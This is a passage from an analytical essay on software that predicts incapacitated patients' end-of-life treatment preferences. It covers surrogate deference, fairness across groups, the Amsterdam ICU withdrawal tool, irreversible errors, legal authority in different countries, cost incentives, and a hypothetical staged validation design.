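Even an advisory prediction might determine the decision in practice. Critics worry that a family facing a painful choice will find it hard to resist a direct, numerical answer, and that a relative who disagrees will feel she has to prove the software wrong. Some critics say hospitals should not use predictions to challenge surrogates or settle family disputes until the predictions have been shown to be more accurate than surrogates.

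Proponents point out that doctors and families already have to give reasons when they disagree. They add that a conflicting prediction might reveal that a son is arguing from his own fear of loss and not from his father's wishes. They want families to have counselling on what the prediction means and the right never to see it. A reviewer of Earp and colleagues' article was not persuaded, and warned that surrogates might feel obliged to use an optional tool, especially if hospital staff were upset by decisions that seemed to go against the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and propose starting with small, controlled studies that measure this pressure.

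The ACPAgent study gives some reason to worry that surrogates will defer to the software. When the software disagreed with participants about their own resuscitation, they sided with it in nine of 19 cases. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, and nobody's life depended on the answer. But a surrogate knows less about the patient's wishes than the participants knew about their own, so she has less basis for rejecting a confident explanation.

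Surrogates seem willing to use a predictor as long as they stay in charge. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for someone else, 21 of whom supported using a predictor. They thought surrogates should determine how to make the decision, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they had decided based on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

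In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that predictions could also improve best-interest decisions. What is good for a patient depends partly on what she cares about, so a surrogate might consult a prediction without treating it as an instruction. This gives the software a more modest role and makes a wrong prediction less damaging.

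### Fairness when groups want different things

Software that predicts preferences could serve some groups worse than others. Ahmad argues that the usual checks for this, which compare outputs or error rates across groups, fit end-of-life decisions poorly. One of Ahmad's examples is that Black patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, which tells staff not to attempt CPR. Mistrust of hospitals, poor communication and different values may all contribute.

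Suppose 30% of white patients at a hospital have a DNR order and 20% of Black patients do, but 25% of the Black patients would want one. Half of the gap reflects their values, and the other half exists because doctors never discussed the order with them. Among 1,000 Black patients, software that reproduces the records would recommend 200 orders and miss at least 50 people who want one. Under demographic parity, a common fairness rule that requires equal rates for both groups, the software would have to recommend 300. At least 50 of those orders would go to people who want CPR, an error that can't be undone. The right number is 250, which can't be determined from the records or the fairness rule.

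Ahmad concludes that hospitals must find out why groups differ before they try to remove the difference. This is sound, but a developer could use it to excuse any gap as cultural. A better check is to ask enough people in each group what they would want, after a proper explanation, and compare the software's predictions with their answers. Equal accuracy across groups is also a conventional fairness measure, and it is a better measure here than equal rates.

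Language models may do badly on this check. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave biased answers to a substantial proportion of questions designed to expose bias, including questions about advance care planning and about patients' ethnicity. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins in Simulating Health Care System* (2025), simulated people's answers clustered around the middle and, on several questions, showed much less distrust of health care than real people's answers. If distrust is one reason a patient wants every possible treatment, a simulation that understates it will be least accurate for distrustful patients, who have the most reason to worry.

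Cultures also differ over who should decide. Ahmad notes that Confucian traditions favour a decision by the whole family, while Islamic ethics stresses consultation among the family and physicians, guided by the patient's wishes and religious duty. Software that predicts one person's preference doesn't suit how some families decide, and Ahmad suggests it might instead help relatives reach an agreement. Such software could also stereotype patients, for example by inferring from a Chinese woman's ethnicity that her sons should decide when she wants to decide alone. The only reliable way to know what she wants is to ask her while she can answer, and to keep asking, because *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably.

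## Why no staged regime has been built for end-of-life decisions

Searches in October 2026 found no hospital or trial that had given an AI system staged authority over resuscitation orders or the withdrawal of life support. The searches covered web pages on AI surrogates in hospitals, medical papers on AI and treatment withdrawal, and preprints on predicting patients' preferences. They did not cover assisted dying, trial registers or regulators' records, so an unpublished pilot could exist.

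*Artificial intelligence across the cancer care continuum* calls end-of-life care the least developed use of AI in cancer treatment. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Care of Terminally Ill Patients* (Gonçalves, Gaudencio and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as a possible help with symptom control, communication and care planning. *Position statement of the Brazilian Society of Nephrology*, which deals with refusing and stopping dialysis, describes validated algorithms as something that might soon help with end-of-life decisions for critically ill patients, not as something hospitals already use.

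### The nearest system, in Amsterdam

The closest thing to an exception is a tool for intensive care doctors deciding whether to withdraw life support. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) asked 36 doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals to decide 25 invented cases each. For each case, the doctors could choose to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. The researchers used these 900 decisions to estimate how much weight the doctors gave to 12 factors, including age, frailty, expected lung damage and whether the patient would probably accept future disability.

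A doctor who enters the same facts about another patient sees what percentage of colleagues would choose each option. The model gives continuing a score c and the one-week trial a score t, while withdrawal always scores 0. The predicted share for continuing is eᶜ / (eᶜ + eᵗ + 1), and the other two shares are calculated the same way.

One example is a slightly frail 70-year-old man who had more than five years to live before this illness. He isn't improving or suffering severely, and he would probably leave intensive care with some heart, lung and neurological problems. If he would possibly accept future disability, the published weights give scores of about 1.85 for continuing treatment and 1.38 for trying another week. The model predicts that 56% of doctors would continue, 35% would try another week and 9% would withdraw treatment. If he would most likely find the disability unacceptable,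 the scores fall to −1.44 and −0.56, and the predicted share who would withdraw rises to 55%.

Someone has to find out what the patient would accept before the tool is useful. No scan or blood test can supply that information, and no other single step on the form changes the prediction as much.

Thoral and colleagues report no use of the tool with real patients. They displayed percentages instead of a recommendation because they worried that it could reinforce majority opinion. Their concern is reasonable, since the percentages describe what doctors think and can't show whether the doctors are right. In similar experiments elsewhere, members of the public chose to withdraw life support more often than doctors and nurses did.

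### An answer that nobody can confirm

A biopsy can prove that DERM was wrong about a mole, but no comparable check exists for a prediction of what an unconscious man would choose, for reasons Earp and colleagues set out. He may have left no record of his views, and he can't answer now. If doctors withdraw treatment and he dies, nobody can ask him. If he recovers, his illness may have changed him, so his answer might differ from the one he would have given before it.

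They reply that every way of deciding for him has the same defect. His wife can't confirm her guess either, and switching to a different standard, such as his best interests, doesn't reveal what he wanted. So researchers should compare the available methods with each other by testing them on people who can still say what they want. Researchers could also include people who were close to losing capacity, predict their wishes only from information recorded beforehand, and compare the predictions with what these patients said shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovering it.

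This would show whether software predicts better than relatives do. But a sample of patients who recover is misleading because it excludes everyone who died after doctors withdrew treatment. If the software wrongly predicted that a woman would refuse a ventilator and her doctors acted on that prediction, she would never appear in the data. More research can reduce this obstacle but not remove it.

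People's wishes also change, which weakens the evidence further. What they say about imagined conditions, especially ones they regard as worse than death, often differs from what they decide when they are actually ill. The ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, reviewed this problem in *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes* (Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues, 2026). In Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, the interviewer raises the case of a young person who says they wouldn't want to live without their legs. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, director of Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, answers that some people with devastating injuries, even severe spinal cord injuries, report a better quality of life a year later than they had before.

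Ahmad calls the resulting mistake the "frozen self" error, in which software presents an outdated wish as a current one. About 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect record of patients' earlier answers would often be out of date.

Software has some advantages here. A predictor could use messages from last month, whereas an advance directive may be ten years old and a son may be remembering a conversation from before his mother's diagnosis. Ahmad suggests dating all recorded preferences and letting patients update them. A developer could also try to model how people adapt to disability, since many of them have described it.

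That last idea raises the harder question of whose wishes the developer should try to predict. Suppose a climber always said she would refuse treatment if she were paralysed, and then a fall breaks her neck and leaves her unconscious. Software might correctly predict both that she would refuse treatment today and that she would be glad to be alive in a year. Better predictions can't settle which of these her doctors should follow. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, by Sinead Prince and her co-authors, argues that the patient's future wellbeing should count alongside her predicted preference, especially when the prediction favours limiting life-sustaining treatment. This seems right for the climber, and it means that even a perfectly accurate preference predictor shouldn't decide alone.

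### Mistakes that a later review can't correct

If software wrongly recommends a DNR order and staff follow it, the patient dies. If it wrongly recommends resuscitation, the patient may survive, and clinicians or relatives can still reconsider. Ahmad therefore proposes training the software to treat a wrongful DNR recommendation as the more serious error.

The same idea gives a rule for acting on a prediction. Let p be the software's predicted probability that the patient would refuse treatment, and suppose that wrongly withholding it is k times as bad as wrongly continuing it. Withholding has an expected harm of k(1 − p), and continuing has an expected harm of p. Withholding is better only if p is greater than k / (k + 1), which is 80% if k is 4 and 90% if k is 9.

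But continuing treatment can also do irreversible harm. A man may spend his last month on a ventilator he would have refused. Another may come off the ventilator with severe brain damage and live for years in the condition he most feared, with no life support left to withdraw. For someone who dreads that outcome more than death, k is below 1, and the rule favours withholding even when a refusal is less likely than not. k is therefore another preference that doctors have to learn from the patient, so a developer can't choose one value for everybody.

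A trial period reduces the problem in many cases. The Amsterdam doctors' middle option is to continue treatment for another week and then decide again, which lets them see whether the patient improves before they do anything final. However, the patient might not have wanted the extra week of treatment.

Irreversibility is thus a reason to demand strong evidence, and relatives and doctors can make equally permanent mistakes. It is also an obstacle in principle to staged authority. Retrospective review works for a lisinopril prescription because a doctor can cancel it the next morning, but by the morning after a ventilator is withdrawn, the patient will usually have died. Spot checks could help later patients, but only by letting some earlier ones die by mistake. The stages for withdrawing life support therefore have to end at prior approval.

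A DNR order is a partial exception, because it has no effect until the patient's heart stops. A doctor who reviews new orders every morning could therefore cancel most mistaken ones in time. But this retrospective review would add little, since a clinician can usually discuss the order before anyone writes it.

### Whose approval counts

In the prescribing pilots, a clinician gives prior approval, but for many end-of-life decisions a clinician is the wrong person to give it. A patient who can still decide may refuse a ventilator even if all his doctors disagree. Once he has lost capacity, who decides for him depends on where he is being treated.

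*End-of-life decision-making is never a solo act* (Nwuba, 2026) compares the two main approaches. Many American states give a lot of procedural weight to surrogates and advance directives, but they differ over how to resolve conflicts between families and clinicians. A surrogate appointed by the patient may have more power to stop life support than a relative who takes the role by default. England's Mental Capacity Act uses a best-interests standard, which relies heavily on clinical judgment but requires attention to the patient's values and past wishes. Relatives' opinions matter under the Act, but relatives can't make the decision unless the patient formally gave them that power.

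Suppose software estimates an 80% chance that a man would refuse long-term ventilation. In an American hospital, the estimate would usually go to his wife as a guide to what he would have chosen, and her agreement would be the main check. In an English hospital, the doctors would treat it as one piece of evidence about his wishes and weigh it with his prospects and what his wife told them. The software would therefore need a different supervisor in each country, and in England its prediction would cover only part of what the doctors had to decide.

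Other places have different rules about who may decide to withdraw treatment. Prince and her co-authors report that Texas lets a doctor withdraw treatment as futile after consulting an ethics committee. In Canada, they write, doctors may not withdraw potentially life-sustaining treatment on their own, and an independent board or the substitute decision-maker makes the final decision. Dutch doctors may withdraw treatment that they consider futile, which helps explain why the Amsterdam researchers built their tool around doctors' judgments.

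A hospital could respond by having the surrogate approve the prediction. That is legally sensible in much of the United States, but the prescribing pilots' method of gathering evidence wouldn't work. A doctor who reviews hundreds of renewals can learn from them, and her clinic can test her with planted errors. A wife acting as surrogate makes this decision once. If she rejects the prediction, nobody can tell whether she has corrected a mistake or made one, so her decision can't contribute to a meaningful agreement rate.

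The objection also doesn't apply to every decision. Whether a ventilator can still achieve anything is largely a medical question, so a clinician is a suitable check on software that helps answer it. But doctors don't always separate the medical question from their own values. When they judge a treatment futile, they may mean that it can't work, that it is very unlikely to work, or that the life it would preserve isn't worth having. In the last case, a doctor who approves the software's answer would be approving a judgment about the worth of someone else's life.

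Liability is a further legal obstacle. *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI* raises the question of who would be liable if an AI recommendation led to an outcome the patient didn't want. A court deciding such a case would have to establish what the patient wanted, which nobody could find out when the decision was made.

Legislators could change many of these rules, for example by requiring hospitals to show the surrogate a prediction or by specifying who is liable if it is wrong. Assisted dying would be harder to include, because the laws that allow it generally require the person to make the request while they have capacity, and a prediction that they would have asked to die can't replace that request. Software might instead help judge whether a person has capacity, but Brendel is doubtful about using language models for that or for working out what somebody would have wanted.

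### Who saves money, and who would buy it

Families may suspect that a hospital wants its software to recommend less treatment, and they have some reason to. Fierce Healthcare reported on a pilot at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, that used AI to find patients who might suit a referral to palliative care or hospice. Before the launch, Mass General Brigham calculated that one of its hospitals could raise its hospice referral rate from 3.7% to 4.2%. That would mean 15 more referrals and potential savings of $411,825 a year, or about $27,000 for each extra patient.

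The figure doesn't show that the hospital referred anyone who would have preferred other treatment. Many people want hospice care and get it too late. But a daughter who learned about the $27,000 might reasonably ask more questions about a prediction that her father would refuse dialysis.

Cost can also be an explicit part of the decision. Prince and her co-authors describe how a tool could rank patients by treatment cost and by chance of success, then combine the two ranks into a single index. They insist that people must make the rationing decision. They also cite evidence that doctors sometimes tell families a treatment is futile when the real reason is its cost. If a hospital used both a cost index and a preference predictor, the family would struggle to tell which one had produced the advice. The index could also be unfair, because patients made sicker by poverty may cost more to treat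 and so appear worse value.

The financial incentive doesn't always favour less treatment, however. A hospital that charges for each day in intensive care earns more the longer the patient stays. An independent body could run the software without the insurer's data and publish how often it errs in each direction. A regulator could require these ordinary safeguards.

The savings argument explains why patients and regulators might block a pilot of a staged regime, but it doesn't explain why no company seems to have proposed one. If hospitals and insurers could save a lot of money with such software, they would have a reason to build it.

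A simpler, commercial explanation fits better. The pilots in Utah began with repeat prescriptions and acne creams, which patients will pay for and which quickly generate hundreds of cases. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people an intensive care unit admits each year lose capacity and then need a decision about withdrawing life support. The unit would take two and a half years to reach the 250 cases that Doctronic needs for a single group of medicines. Each case would involve a grieving family and a possible lawsuit, and the company would be selling something few people want to think about in advance.

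The doctors who would use software that predicts patients' preferences are also generally hesitant about it, according to a survey of German anaesthetists and internists cited by Earp and colleagues. Those surveyed worried that they couldn't see how it reached an answer and that it would miss what was particular about each patient, but they expected it to save time and reduce bias.

The commercial obstacle could disappear while the ethical ones remain. Earp and colleagues expect developers to build software that simulates individual people for other purposes, and they think a preference predictor could grow out of that work. They write that setting one up would still take substantial resources, but that each use could then cost relatively little. Hospitals are also willing to adopt end-of-life software, as several did with Epic's mortality index. Low running costs would make a pilot more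 likely but would not make it safer.

### Time as part of the care

Another objection, from SIAARTI's ethics committee, is to how the software would reach its answer. The committee was responding to a 2024 proposal by Brender and colleagues to use AI for incapacitated patients who had left no directive and had nobody to describe their wishes reliably. The software would search patients' recorded conversations with clinicians for their end-of-life preferences, or build a "social portrait" from purchases, social media and other digital traces.

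The committee thinks a hospital should reject the proposal in its current form. Patients might say less if they know that strangers may later replay the conversation. A transcript also omits pauses and tone of voice. And software that looks for a consistent pattern might discount the most important conversation. If a woman tells her doctors at nine appointments that she wants to keep fighting, and at the tenth that she has had enough, the tenth statement is the one that matters, but the software might discount it because it differs from the rest.

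Better software might fix that mistake, but it would not resolve the committee's deeper worry that clinicians who can get an answer from software may stop listening to patients and working out a plan with them. The committee argues that this listening and planning is part of medical care, and Italy's Law 219 of 2017 likewise states that time spent on communication between doctor and patient is time of care.

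Brendel would welcome AI's help with prognosis, but she said a family can't decide what to do from a 5% chance of survival alone. They might fight for that chance if the patient was healthy before a violent assault, but decline it if the patient was worn out by years of illness and had said so. When the interviewer asked whether humans should always make these decisions, she called "always" a strong word but found it hard to imagine wanting to give up our humanity in such consequential decisions.

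One reply is that these conversations often don't happen, and software would replace very little for patients who never have one. The committee itself accepts that many clinicians lack the training and time for them. Even with prompts, most visits with high-risk patients in the Pennsylvania trial had no documented conversation. A man who arrives unconscious and has no family or friends has only staff who don't know him to deliberate on his behalf.

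This reply succeeds if deliberation matters only because it leads to better decisions, since researchers could then test whether software does as well. But if relatives and doctors also owe it to a dying person to think about him, even a perfect predictor would not fulfil that duty. This would be an obstacle in principle, unlike the shortage of evidence or buyers.

The argument rules out letting the software's answer replace the family's conversation, but a family can read a prediction and still spend the evening talking about their father. It therefore counts much more against giving software authority than against letting it advise. The patient's own view should also carry weight. A widow who wants to spare her children the decision may care more about that than about how long they deliberate.

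### A hypothetical design

No hospital has proposed the following arrangement. It shows how far a hospital could extend the methods used for prescriptions and images to the wishes of patients who might lose capacity.

To test the software's predictions in shadow mode, the hospital recruits 400 seriously ill people who can still decide for themselves. With their permission, the software reads their records and messages, predicts whether each would accept more than two weeks on a ventilator, and locks its prediction. A clinician then asks the patient, and a relative separately guesses the patient's answer.

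Suppose the software is right about 304 of 400 patients (76%) and the relatives about 272 (68%). The difference is eight percentage points, with a confidence interval from about two to 14 if the software's mistakes are unrelated to the relatives'. The software could still be little better than always guessing the most common answer, which would be right 75% of the time if 300 of the patients gave it. The hospital should therefore require the software to beat both the relatives and that constant guess. It should also report separately how many patients wanted the ventilator when the software predicted they would refuse it.

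If the predictions are good enough, the software drafts a page about what matters to each patient, and the patient corrects it. For a retired teacher, the software might write that she would accept two weeks on a ventilator if her doctors expected her to recognise her family afterwards. She changes "two weeks" to "a few days" and adds that her sister should decide if her children disagree. The hospital asks her to review the page again every six months and after any major change in her health.

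This stage could do a lot of good even if the hospital never went further, because the patient ends up with something close to an advance directive. However, the corrections are poor evidence of accuracy because people may accept a plausible sentence that isn't quite true, as some participants in the ACPAgent study may have done. The hospital could ask a few of the questions before showing the draft and check whether the answers match it.

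When a patient loses capacity, the surrogate first writes down what she thinks he would want. She then receives a report with his corrected summary and his relevant remarks, quoted word for word, with the date and who he was speaking to. Beatrice Marchegiani proposes retrieving remarks in this way in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, so that families can judge whether a remark was serious or a joke. The software's own prediction comes last, with its error rates, and only if the surrogate wants to see it.

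An ethics committee would review every case in which the surrogate and the report disagree, every case without a surrogate, and a sample of the rest. Ahmad likewise wants appeals against an AI surrogate to go to people, preferably an ethics committee. The human surrogate, or in England the doctors, would still make the decision.

The staged design stops working here because the 76% accuracy was measured in people who could answer questions. Patients who lose capacity may be older or more isolated, and many will have had a sudden stroke before anyone asked them about ventilators. If the software were right about only 60% of them, the hospital would have no direct way to find out.

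A staged regime could check the software's predictions by asking patients who recover what they would have wanted. Suppose 50 patients regain capacity and the software was right about 40 of them. The confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 67% to 89%, which is too wide to show whether it did better than relatives. The 50 would also include almost nobody whose doctors had withdrawn life support, so the check would still miss the most dangerous mistakes.

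An agreement rule doesn't help either. Utah requires 95% agreement from Nolla's acne software. Relatives, who are correct roughly 68% of the time, would fall far short of that, and patients' own earlier statements would too if only about 70% of preferences stay the same. A rule that disqualifies both is too strict a condition for giving advice.

The hospital could require only that the software do better than relatives, which is roughly the minimum that Prince and her co-authors suggest for AI in futility decisions. That standard is sensible for showing a surrogate the report but poor for letting a prediction take effect unless somebody objects, because software that was right 76% of the time would still be wrong about nearly one patient in four. For a patient with no surrogate, the ethics committee would be the only check, and it would have no better way than the software to find out what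 the patient wanted.
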